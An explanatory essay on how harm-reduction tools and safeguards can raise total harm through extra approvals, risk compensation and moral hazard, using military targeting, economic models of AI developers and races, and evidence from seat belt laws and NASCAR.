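# When tools that reduce harm make harmful decisions easier to approve

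## How a tool that reduces harm can lead to more harm

Militaries, courts, lenders and AI developers use tools that estimate how much harm a decision will do, and many of these tools also help reduce that harm. The tools can still increase total harm, because people approve decisions they would otherwise have rejected. For example, planners of an air strike on a building where a militia keeps weapons expect a large bomb to kill 12 civilians, and the commander refuses. They redo the estimate with a smaller bomb, the figure falls to 4, and the commander approves. The new plan is much safer than the old one, but the commander had already rejected the old one, so approving the new plan raises the strike's expected civilian deaths from zero to 4.

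The smaller bomb saves eight people if the commander would otherwise have approved a strike that killed 12, but it adds four deaths if the commander would otherwise have refused to strike. The paperwork could look identical in both cases, and anyone reading it later would probably count eight lives saved.

The numbers are invented, but planners do make this kind of switch. The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003) described a then-new US military program that took five to ten minutes to model the damage from a particular bomb dropped by a particular aircraft at a given altitude. If civilians were at risk, targeting specialists could try a smaller weapon, a delayed fuse, another aircraft or another angle of attack.

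### The terms

Bugsplat is a *harm-reduction tool*, meaning a procedure, score, filter or model that estimates the harm of a decision, lowers it, or both. The *harm estimate* is the figure or grade for expected harm that the approver sees before deciding, here 12 and then 4. The *approval threshold* is the highest harm estimate at which the approver will say yes, either at all or without going to a higher authority. This commander's threshold is at least 4 but less than 12.

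*Harm per decision* is the average harm that an approved decision does, which may differ from the estimate. *Total harm* is the number of approved decisions multiplied by the harm per decision. *Marginal approvals* are decisions that the approver allows with the tool but would have refused without it, such as the strike at 4.

A *safeguard* is anything that makes an activity less dangerous, such as a seat belt. For an AI system, it is a measure that reduces the harm the system can do in use, such as a filter, monitoring, or limits on access. *Residual risk* is the risk that assessors judge to remain after accounting for safeguards, so it serves as the harm estimate in an AI release. *Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a safeguard has made a given action safer. *Moral hazard* means taking more risk because someone else bears some of the cost.

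Harm per decision can fall while total harm rises, and officials tend to have the per-decision figure to hand. *Thanatotactics*, Eyal Weizman's 2006 essay on Israel's targeted killings, reports a claim by the head of the Israeli air force that the civilian share of those killed in such strikes had fallen from about half to a fifth. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show how many strikes there were.

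### When extra approvals are justified

A rise in approvals can be justified, because a smaller weapon is a sound reason to reconsider a strike. Refusing the strike also put lives at risk, since the weapons stayed in the building and could still be used to kill people. If the strike expected to kill 4 people prevents an attack that would have killed 40, the commander was right to reverse the refusal, and the tool made a good decision possible.

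A similar problem arises in climate policy, where writers have argued for years over whether technologies for cooling the planet or removing carbon would weaken the effort to cut emissions. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, point out that finding such an effect does not settle whether to use the technology. The weaker effort only sometimes cancels out the technology's benefit, and policymakers can add other measures to counter it. Reynolds, in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, adds that people who cut back on one precaution because they have gained another may still be better off.

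The defence of marginal approvals assumes honest estimates. It weakens if the approver overstates the benefits or the estimate understates the harm, and the people who judge a target's value are often the people who want to strike it. Weizman raises this objection to the whole idea of choosing the lesser evil, arguing that security forces gain freedom of action from a generous judgement, and that elected bodies tend to make their judgements in the aftermath of an attack, when moderation is hardest. The defence also runs into trouble when the people at risk have no say, however accurate the estimates are. A patient who accepts a dangerous operation stands to gain from it, but nobody asked the four civilians near the weapons store, and they may gain nothing.

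### Three routes to more harm

In the opening case, the commander approves more strikes, but each does less harm than the version the commander refused. Weizman argues that people tolerate a less brutal measure more easily and so apply it more often, until the lesser evils add up to a greater one. His example is the rubber-coated steel bullet. He writes that Israeli soldiers see it as a sign of restraint and fire it so freely that it kills and maims many demonstrators, mainly children. It is hard to tell whether the bullets increased harm overall without knowing how often the soldiers would otherwise have fired live rounds or not fired at all.

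That comparison is also central to the case of air strikes. The Israeli air force chief argued that the only alternative to air attacks was a ground operation and the reoccupation of Gaza. If he was right, each strike replaced something worse. But a ground attack followed within weeks, so it is hard to credit the strikes with preventing one.

An approval threshold applies to one decision at a time, so it gives little protection against harm that accumulates over many decisions. A commander whose limit is an expected toll of 5 per strike can approve fifty strikes at 4 each, with a total expected toll of 200, and never exceed the limit. In *665*, Weizman (2016) makes this complaint about military calculation generally, saying that planners begin each calculation as if nothing had accumulated before it. Speed may add to the problem. The alternative to Bugsplat was a fuller analysis at a specialist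 centre, which took at least four hours. A staff that gets its answer in ten minutes can put more proposals in front of a commander. Enough additional marginal approvals would cancel the tool's safety gain, and the number required is simple to calculate.

Riskier decisions can do the same damage even if the number of approvals doesn't rise. The officials who described Bugsplat to The Seattle Times said it could "embolden" commanders to order bigger bombs than they would have chosen with cruder methods. The older method was to draw a circle around the target. Suppose a school lies inside the circle, and the more exact model predicts that the blast would miss it. The commander can now choose a bigger bomb. This is not improper, and the school is safe if the model is right. But the bigger bomb reduces the safety gain, and civilians get no benefit if it brings the expected deaths back up to the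 old limit.

AI developers could make a similar trade. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets every company make many of its systems safe with little loss of performance. This might not always lead to safer systems, because a company could use the gain to release a more powerful system instead.

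The remaining way a tool can lead to more harm is by giving an estimate that is too low, so that a strike is approved when it should have been refused. Suppose the commander's limit is 5 deaths, the estimate is 4, and strikes of this type kill 9 people on average. The commander then approves a strike whose expected deaths exceed the commander's own limit. Estimates that are too high don't offset this error, because a strike with too high an estimate tends to be refused. So even a tool that is right on average will tend to understate the harm of the strikes that are approved.

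People can trust a tool more than the evidence justifies, as the early reception of Bugsplat shows. Brigadier General Kelvin Coppock, an Air Force intelligence director, told The Seattle Times that the program would let the service hit the targets it wanted "with confidence that we're not going to cause collateral damage". The military had approved it two months earlier and had never used it in a war. Some defence experts doubted it would help much with rapid strikes on moving targets, the hardest problem air commanders faced.

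### Moral hazard and risk compensation

The idea that protection changes behaviour is old in insurance. The term "moral hazard" dates from the nineteenth-century industry, and according to Jebari and colleagues, its users never quite agreed on what it meant. Some used it to mean arson, others carelessness or bad character. One commentator complained in 1885 that it was a "jumble of ideas".

Economists gave it a narrower meaning. In a 1963 article on the economics of medical care, Kenneth Arrow observed that insurance works best when policyholders can't control the insured event, but that they always have some control. For example, carelessness affects the chance of a fire. The cost of medical treatment depends partly on the illness, but also on the choice of doctor and how much care the patient is willing to use. Arrow noted that widespread medical insurance seems to increase the demand for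 care. Insurers respond with coinsurance, which requires the patient to pay a share of the cost.

Arrow also looked at the doctor, who acts as a check for the insurer by certifying that a treatment is necessary. He thought this check was weak, because prescribing more may be convenient for the doctor and please the patient, while the insurer pays. An approver who signs off on a risk to other people is in much the same position. Arrow still supported insurance, and called the welfare case for it "overwhelming".

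The economist Mark Pauly replied to Arrow in 1968. *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history from the health-economics institute Penn LDI, quotes his argument that patients who use more care once they have insurance show "rational economic behavior" and not "moral perfidy". The cost of an extra visit is spread over everyone who buys the policy, so the patient has no reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that complete insurance is not always best, and Arrow found this convincing in a response printed directly after the comment. By the same reasoning, a harm-reduction tool can lead to a gradual rise in approvals even when every approver acts reasonably on the costs he or she faces.

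The insurance definition has changed little since. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most advanced AI systems, describes moral hazard as a reduced incentive to take care once an insurer has taken on the risk, and says its size depends mainly on how much the policy covers. It lists remedies including deductibles, monitoring, and refusing cover to customers who do not follow set safety practices.

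Risk compensation needs only one person, who feels safer and therefore takes more risks. The standard example, which the economist Sam Peltzman made famous in 1975, is a driver who puts on a seat belt and drives less carefully. Lin (2013), a legal scholar writing on geoengineering, distinguishes this from moral hazard, which assumes two parties whose interests diverge, such as a government and a bank too big to fail. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) observe in *Green Moral Hazards* that "moral hazard" is often a misnomer for direct risk compensation, in cases where no higher authority shields anyone from the consequences.

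The evidence is firmer for moral hazard than for risk compensation. Lin finds moral hazard in health insurance, bank deposit guarantees and flood insurance, but the review he cites on risk compensation found it after some safety measures and not others. Reynolds calls the general evidence on both inconclusive. He and Lin may disagree less than they seem to, since Lin's strongest cases are ones in which somebody else pays. Workers' compensation is a useful test because part of the cost goes back to the employer, who controls the danger. Injury rates do not necessarily rise with coverage, and researchers attribute this to premiums that increase for employers with poor safety records.

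Lin also lists what makes risk compensation more or less likely: how visible the protection is, how much it changes a person's sense of the risk, what the person wants, and how much control they have. By these factors, a harm estimate seems likely to lead to risk compensation. The approver sees it just before deciding, it is meant to inform a judgement of risk, and the approver controls the outcome.

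### When the approver does not bear the harm

A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt can still get hurt, and fear of injury limits how much of the safety gain the driver gives up. The commander has no such limit because the four remaining deaths fall on strangers, which is the moral hazard. There is also risk compensation, since the fall from 12 deaths to 4 makes the strike look acceptable. Each effect makes the other worse, because the tool supplies a reason to go ahead and distance from the harm removes the main reason to stop.

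The commander does face other deterrents, such as blame, legal exposure, a bad conscience, or the delay of asking a superior. A tool can reduce these by more than it reduces deaths. If the estimate is 12 deaths, the commander may need a general's signature, but at 4 perhaps only his or her own. Weizman goes further and argues that the mere fact of having calculated comes to justify the attack. He also points to NATO's bombing of Kosovo and Belgrade in 1999, when aircraft flew high to protect their crews. NATO had no combat deaths, and the bombs killed about five hundred civilians. That case is about protecting the attacker, not estimating harm, but it shows how risk can shift when only one side decides how to divide it.

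Brigadier General Charles Dunlap, then a senior Air Force lawyer, saw an opposite effect. He told The Seattle Times that programs like Bugsplat keep a record of the options a commander had, so commanders who depart from them will have to explain themselves later. This puts some of the burden back on the approver, but it affects a commander who overrides the tool much more than one who approves a fiftieth strike with an estimate of 4.

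How much of the harm falls on whoever approves a decision varies by field. A commander or a more senior official approves a military strike, and civilians near the target bear the harm. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the harm falls on the defendant in jail or on the victims of any crime the defendant commits after release. A lender approves a loan and shares the damage from a default with the borrower, unless it has sold the loan. The company that built an AI system usually approves its release, and the harm can reach both users and people who have never used the system.

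## Calculating when extra approvals cancel the safety gain

Suppose a tool lowers harm per decision by a fraction m. If approvals grow by a factor of G, total harm is multiplied by G × (1 − m), so it rises whenever G is larger than 1/(1 − m). If the tool cuts harm per decision by 10%, a rise in approvals of about 11% cancels the gain. For a 50% cut, approvals have to double to cancel it, and for a 90% cut they have to grow tenfold.

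Weizman reports a claim that the civilian share of the dead in Israel's targeted killings fell from about half to a fifth, a cut of 60%. If each strike killed as many people as before, Israel would have had to carry out more than two and a half times as many strikes for civilian deaths to rise.

Kahn, Marseille and Auvert (2006) used the same rule in *Cost-Effectiveness of Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in a South African Setting* to ask how much more risk men would have to take to lose the protection of circumcision. A randomised trial had found that circumcision cut a man's risk of infection by 60%. The remaining 40% of the risk rises in proportion to risky behaviour, so the net protection is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 + the rise in risky behaviour), which reaches zero when risky behaviour rises by 150%. The circumcised men in the trial had 18% more sexual contacts than the others, and the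 researchers assumed a 25% rise in risky behaviour in a wider programme, which would still avert half the risk. With their most pessimistic figure for protection, 34%, a 52% rise would cancel the benefit, and a 25% rise would leave a net protection of only 17.5%.

When the rule is applied to approvals, m is the fall in average harm across everything the approver now allows, including the marginal approvals. It is easy to confuse this with the amount by which the tool lowers the harm of a given decision, because a test of the tool would measure that. The two figures can be very different.

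### An example with 400 decisions

Suppose an office is considering 400 possible decisions. Their expected harm is spread evenly from 0 to 40, so there are ten decisions for each unit of harm. Each decision brings 10 units of benefit, measured on the same scale as harm, and the approver allows any decision whose estimated harm is 10 or less. Without a tool, the approver allows 100 decisions with an average harm of 5.

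| Case | Approved | Total harm | Total benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Tool halves harm, no new decisions available | 100 | 250 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Tool halves harm, new decisions available | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool halves only the estimate, new decisions available | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

If the tool leads to no new approvals, halving harm cuts the total from 500 to 250. But here the tool also brings another 100 decisions under the approval threshold. Each of these decisions used to carry a harm of 10 to 20 and now carries 5 to 10.

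Total harm doubles when approvals double, although putting the 50% cut into the break-even rule would wrongly predict no change. The old decisions now do an average harm of 2.5, but the marginal approvals do 7.5 because they were more dangerous to begin with. The average over all 200 is 5, the same as before the tool. Since harm per decision hasn't fallen, m is zero and any growth in approvals adds to total harm.

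It is safer to compare the harm the tool prevents on the old decisions with the harm done by the new ones. The tool prevents 250 in harm on the old decisions, and 34 marginal approvals at 7.5 each are enough to cancel that. If the office had only 20 refused decisions with a harm between 10 and 20, total harm would come to about 400, and the tool would have reduced it. The result depends heavily on how many refused decisions are just above the threshold, and an office that keeps records of its refusals can count them before it adopts the tool.

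Doubling the harm is consistent with the approver's own standard, because each extra approval brings 10 units of benefit and does at most 10 units of harm. Net benefit rises from 500 to 1,000, but the people harmed now bear 1,000 units of harm instead of 500.

The bottom row is much worse. The tool halves the estimated harm but doesn't reduce the harm itself, so the approver allows decisions that do up to 20 units of harm. The 100 marginal approvals bring 1,000 units of benefit and do 1,500 units of harm, which cancels the whole gain on the old decisions. The approver can't see this because the estimates on file total 1,000 and the apparent net benefit is 1,000 in each of the last two rows.

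Real tools probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the tool cuts estimated harm by half but actual harm by only a quarter. The approver again allows 200 decisions. Total harm is 1,500 and net benefit is 500, so the office is no better off than without the tool and does three times the harm.

### When the approver chooses how much risk to take

Approvers can also respond to a safety gain by making riskier decisions, like the commander who switches to a bigger bomb. The economist Philip Trammell has a simple model of this kind of choice that uses an AI developer as its example.

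People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer then picks a level of capability, C. The system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is:

exp(−C/S)

This is 1 when C is zero. It falls as C grows, and it falls more slowly when S is large. If the system is safe, the developer's payoff is C + k. Trammell measures capability by its payoff, so one more unit of C means whatever extra capability makes the developer one unit better off. He sets the payoff from catastrophe at zero. That makes k the value, to the developer, of a world without the risky system, compared with a catastrophe. The developer's expected payoff is then:

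exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A little more capability raises the payoff but lowers the chance of living to enjoy it. To find the best C, take the derivative and set it to zero:

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be zero, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the developer does best to choose C = 0 and take no risk. Otherwise, substituting C = S − k into the first formula gives a survival probability of exp(−(1 − k/S)).

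The table shows the results for k = 1. The last two columns put a cap of 3 on C, for reasons explained below.

| Safety work, S | C with no cap | Survival | C capped at 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

With no cap, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The developer's choice is still reasonable, because its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89 as S rises from 1 to 2 to 4. Harm and net benefit also rose together in the office example, where both doubled.

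Survival falls because capability grows by a larger proportion than safety work. The developer adds capability until one more unit would raise its payoff by the same percentage as it lowers survival. When S doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of capability lowers survival by half as much as before, so the developer lets C + k double, from 2 to 4. Because k stays at 1, C triples, from 1 to 3. Trammell compares safety work to a price cut on capability, since a shopper who finds that carrots are cheaper may go home with fewer potatoes.

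### What k means

A developer with a high k is content with the world as it is and has a lot to lose. If k is zero, the developer thinks life without the system is as bad as a catastrophe. The chance of survival is then 37% regardless of the amount of safety work, because the developer uses the whole gain to increase capability. If k is negative, the developer thinks life without the system is even worse than a catastrophe, and safety work does improve the chance of survival. For example, with k = −1, it rises from 14% to 22% to 29% as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4.

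In this model, safety work helps with a desperate developer but backfires with a careful one, because the careful developer was holding back due to the danger and safety work removes that reason. Survival is still higher with the careful developer at every level of S. A commander who can easily live with refusing a strike is in a similar position, because they have the most refusals to reverse.

The size of the effect depends on how risk grows with capability. Trammell also considers a survival probability of 1 − C²/S, where the first increases in capability add almost no risk. If k is zero, safety work again makes no difference, and survival stays at two thirds. If k is 1, survival falls from 89% to 81% as S goes from 1 to 4, compared with the fall from 100% to 47% in the table. Nobody is likely to know the true curve for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the model is more useful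 for predicting the direction of the effect than its size.

### Why the cap matters

There is usually a limit to how much anyone can gain by taking more risk. An airline that flew recklessly would save its passengers a few minutes and perhaps some of the fare. Trammell represents this limit with a ceiling on C. In the table, the developer reaches the ceiling of 3 when S is 4. After that, it can't respond to further safety gains by taking more risk, so survival rises to 69% at S = 8 and 83% at S = 16. Even with that much safety work, survival is well below the 100% that the developer started with.

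Trammell thinks this U-shape is typical, and aviation seems to fit it. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common, which meant more crashes. Later improvements made each flight far safer, and by then airlines had little to gain from taking extra risks.

The effect of any particular tool therefore depends on how far people are from the ceiling when they start using it. Trammell uses heroin as an example where they are very far from it. He supposes that danger is the main reason people use it so much less than alcohol. If heroin were made exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol and then kill more people than alcohol does now. This is a thought experiment, but it is a fair warning about tools for activities that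 people avoid mainly because they are dangerous.

The sharp corner at the ceiling is a simplification. Trammell expects the gains from extra risk to shrink gradually in practice, so some compensation would always occur, though very little near the ceiling.

### When the developer is wrong about safety

So far the developer has known exactly how safe its system is. Suppose instead that it always thinks people have done twice as much safety work as they have, so it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival falls from 37% to 22% to 17% as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4, compared with 100%, 61% and 47% for a developer that knows the truth. The error makes survival much lower at every level of safety work, but it doesn't change whether more safety work helps or hurts.

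Overestimating a particular improvement is more dangerous. Suppose S stays at 1, but the developer believes a new safeguard has raised it to 2. The developer then moves from C = 0 to C = 1, and survival drops from 100% to 37%. If the safeguard had worked, survival would have been 61%. The office tool that halved only the estimate caused the same kind of error. Underestimating an improvement helps, because the developer will do less to offset it.

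One reader of the model doubted that developers and safety researchers have very different goals, and thought they mostly disagree about the facts. Trammell accepted that this might be the bigger reason for their different choices. But he pointed out that the logic is the same if one side thinks the risk is, for example, half as large as the other side does. The result would change if they disagreed about how much good the safety work does.

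The model also treats every catastrophe as equally bad. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, drops that assumption. It gives the example of a climber who uses chalk to improve her grip, which lets her climb higher before she falls and makes the fall worse. Similarly, a safety measure could increase expected harm if it only postpones an AI system's first failure while the system grows more powerful. The argument depends on the failure coming eventually. The conclusion doesn't follow if the chalk gets the climber safely to the top or the extra time lets engineers fix the fault.

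### Is the effect usually partial?

Trammell does not think safety work normally backfires. In most cases researchers have measured, making something safer does seem to make people at least somewhat safer (see the next section). One explanation is that a full reversal happens only if the decision-maker would rather go without the technology than suffer the catastrophe, and is far from the ceiling. Trammell thinks the second condition often fails. People also take time to respond, and until they do, they get the full safety gain. A gain that lasts several years is worth having even if it later disappears.

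The delay also makes the effect easy to miss. A safety researcher who publishes a result and sees no change in what companies release a month later has learned very little about what they will release in three years. Similarly, an office that checks its approval rate soon after adopting a tool could miss a later increase.

The main objection to applying this to AI is that developers may not be holding back. If companies are already building and releasing systems about as fast as they can, they have no restraint to give up, and safety work is simply good. One reader who made this objection added that developers might never hold back. The reader also warned that if they did, the one that most underrated the risk would go ahead anyway. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how large the risks are, so it could be useful exactly where compensation is strongest.

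Trammell largely agreed. He said he did not know whether the effect was large for AI, and guessed that it was weak for now because safety worries were not constraining companies much. He expected it to grow stronger if developers became able to build systems with enormous benefits and large risks, since they would then have a strong reason to hold back and a lot to gain from any safeguard that let them go ahead. He also readily accepted that much safety research works by informing people about risk, and thought the possibility of compensation was a reason for it to keep doing so.

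The objection may be getting weaker. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down development, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their companies may not show the same restraint when deciding on a release. But if they do start to hold back because of risk, they will be closer to the careful developer in the table than to the one at the ceiling.

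### Adding a rival

Trammell's developer has no competitors. A rival would give it another reason to trade a safety gain for capability, because a more powerful system would also help it win. The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager and four colleagues, covers this situation and underlies GovAI's web app and its hypothetical safety breakthrough. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that competition between companies can cancel the whole benefit of such a breakthrough.

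This model also has a ceiling, called the performance boundary, beyond which more performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. Companies that care little about safety are already at the boundary, so every safety improvement reduces risk. Companies that care somewhat about safety are below it. Small improvements may not make them any safer, and total safety starts to rise only once safety is cheap enough for them to reach the boundary. The boundary may also move if safety research helps companies build more powerful systems.

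Modeling Cooperation is more doubtful than Trammell about a full reversal. In the tradeoff model, a safety improvement can raise total risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group calls these assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. Trammell's reversal also relies on a convenient formula, so neither model is strong evidence that reversals are common. Both make it plausible that people will lose part of a safety gain, and that small gains are the most vulnerable.

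### Two states in a race

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find a reversal in a different model. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully, such as an AI weapon. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. States may learn more over time, and a state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

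The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is between 0 and −1, and each side gets −1 in a disaster. The draft calls the size of the loser's penalty *enmity*. If enmity is low, a state doesn't much mind losing, so it has little reason to risk a disaster.

In one of the draft's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state starts out ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the powerful version's risk is below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version they can at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can end up waiting, and they use the powerful version only if that state catches up. Above about 20%, both wait at first, and they use the weaker version if they draw level. A safety improvement that cuts the powerful version's risk from 22% to 16% therefore moves the two states from the most cautious of these behaviours to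 the most reckless.

In this example, an improvement also has to be large to make the states safer. When the states are level and the powerful version has a 22% risk, they use the weaker one, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 9%. If the risk of the powerful version falls to 19%, they switch to it, and the chance of disaster rises to about 20%. The chance of disaster doesn't return to 9% until the powerful version's risk falls to about 8%. Any improvement that leaves that risk between 19% and about 8% puts both states in more danger than at the start.

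GovAI's summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes safety steps as "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation" when competitors are not already using the riskiest technologies. The proof covers evenly matched states and requires the weaker version to be quite safe and to have a middling chance of success, since otherwise states would have no reason to choose it over the powerful version or over waiting. For a race with a leader, the evidence is a wide range of numerical calculations. The draft assumes that states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available, and real rivals may do worse. But the result still holds with more than two states, and when a disaster hurts only the state that caused it.

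Safety improvements reduce risk more reliably when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already using their most powerful versions, and making those versions safer reduces the danger. Safety improvements help with Trammell's desperate developer for the same reason. In the model, however, more enmity never lowers the overall risk and often raises it, so this result doesn't justify hostility.

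A state that has fallen behind can be especially dangerous if it badly wants to win and has a fair chance with the technology it already has, because it may gamble on something it barely understands. In that case, the race becomes safer if the state catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since human participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. If enmity is moderate or the state is too far behind to have a real chance, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

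### Different kinds of safety gain

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the type of safety improvement matters as well as its size. Two firms choose how fast to develop their technology while a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, there is a constant danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can *race*, developing at full speed, or *pace*, staying level with the threshold and running no risk.

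If the danger above the threshold is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep each other to a safe pace, because neither wants to lose its future profits. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. So a safeguard that reduces the danger above the threshold can lead firms that were keeping to a safe pace to start racing.

For example, suppose the profit figures come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the threshold rises at half of the firms' top speed, and the danger is constant above it. The firms can't sustain a safe pace if the disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, and permanent racing is not an equilibrium if the rate is above 1. Suppose the rate is 1.2 and the firms are keeping to a safe pace, so the actual risk is zero. A safeguard then cuts the rate by two thirds, to 0.4. Each firm now earns more by racing, whatever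 the other does. If both race, they stay above the threshold permanently, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

Research that raises the threshold faster has the opposite effect. If the rate stays at 0.4 but the threshold rises at 85% of the firms' top speed, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a safe pace again. They give up little growth by staying safe, so they have less to gain from running ahead. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats that outside harm as a cause of racing separate from impatience and the desire to win.

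## Whether people take more risks when a safeguard is added

All these models assume that people take more risks once a safeguard makes doing so less dangerous. Economists have looked for this behaviour mostly in drivers, because cars have become much safer and governments count road deaths carefully. People seem to respond this way in some settings, but the added risk usually cancels only part of the safety gain, and in everyday driving it is often too small to detect.

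### Peltzman and the first car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Technological studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. These studies assumed that people would drive as before.

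Sam Peltzman tested that assumption in 1975. He estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate, and found no benefit. In his abstract, quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, he calls the offset "virtually complete". He blamed drivers because the figures over time implied that the rules had saved some people inside cars, while pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents had gone up. A seat belt can't make a crash worse for a pedestrian, so extra pedestrian deaths point to a change in driving. Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety for "driving intensity", meaning speed and thrills. The economist Armen Alchian applied the same reasoning in reverse when he proposed a spear on every steering wheel, aimed at the driver's heart, to reduce tailgating.

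The weak part of Peltzman's study is its estimate of how many people would have died without the safety rules, which depends on the variables included. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed his equations for the trend over time and found them unstable. *Critical analysis of Peltzman's effects of automobile safety regulation* objected to his combined death rates and found that the rules had reduced deaths once the model accounted separately for the involvement of cars and motorcycles. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to the model altered Peltzman's result, and estimated that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran the basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and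 Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering gains were far larger.

Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work". He said in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still expects people to offset some of the benefit of any regulation, and says his critics dispute only how much. That is true of some critics, but the claim that drivers cancelled the whole safety gain has not held up.

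### Seat belt laws

The strongest evidence against a large increase in risk-taking on ordinary roads comes from Cohen and Einav's 2003 study, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which can make belts appear to cause deaths. To avoid this bias, Cohen and Einav used the introduction of seat belt laws to estimate the effect of belt use. Nearly every state passed such a law between 1984 and 1997, at dates that seem to have depended more on politics than on death rates. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, and weaker laws raised it by about 11.

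Cohen and Einav analyzed 556 yearly observations from the 50 states and Washington, DC, and found that a 10% rise in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 1.3%. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts can't protect, showed no statistically significant change. Without an adjustment for lasting differences between states, higher belt use appears to go with more deaths both inside and outside cars, which is how earlier researchers could have reached the opposite conclusion.

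The estimate for people outside cars is imprecise. For a 10% rise in belt use, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% fewer deaths to about 2% more. But about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and only 5,000 outside them, so even a 2% increase in deaths outside cars would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside them.

Cohen and Einav found one anomaly when they estimated the laws' effect directly rather than through belt use. In one version of the analysis, stricter laws were associated with 8% to 9% more deaths outside cars. They couldn't explain this, but they doubted it was risk compensation because the effect vanished in another version. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the work in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, adding data up to 2019. Over the longer period, the increase in deaths outside cars was no longer statistically significant,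 and stricter laws still cut deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. In most of their tests, deaths outside cars didn't change. However, when they gave more weight to populous states, moving from a weaker law to a stricter one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. Some risk compensation is therefore possible, but far too little to cancel the benefit.

Maheshri and Winston (2026) are much harsher about the field as a whole in their review, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They argue that crash tests leave out drivers' choices, while police accident reports leave out every trip that ended safely. The second objection applies to Traynor's *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993), which used individual accident reports and concluded that people drive more aggressively and less attentively as conditions become safer. Maheshri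 and Winston think statewide data can give credible answers, but only to a narrow range of questions. They had previously worked on a 2006 study in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. Whether drivers take more risks may depend on the device.

### Racing drivers

Sobel and Nesbit thought road data were too aggregated to show clearly whether drivers take more risks in safer cars. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), they instead studied races from 1972 to 1993 in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series. They found that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Total injuries still fell, according to their conclusion, which is quoted in Microeconomics and Behaviour's *Safer Cars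 and NASCAR* (2010).

If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, it would take about an 11% rise in recklessness to cancel a 10% safety gain, so these drivers offset a little under a fifth of the gain. Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and got a higher estimate. The economics blog Sex-Drugs-Economics (2014) reports it as up to 3.8% more recklessness for a 10% safety gain, which would cancel about a third of the gain.

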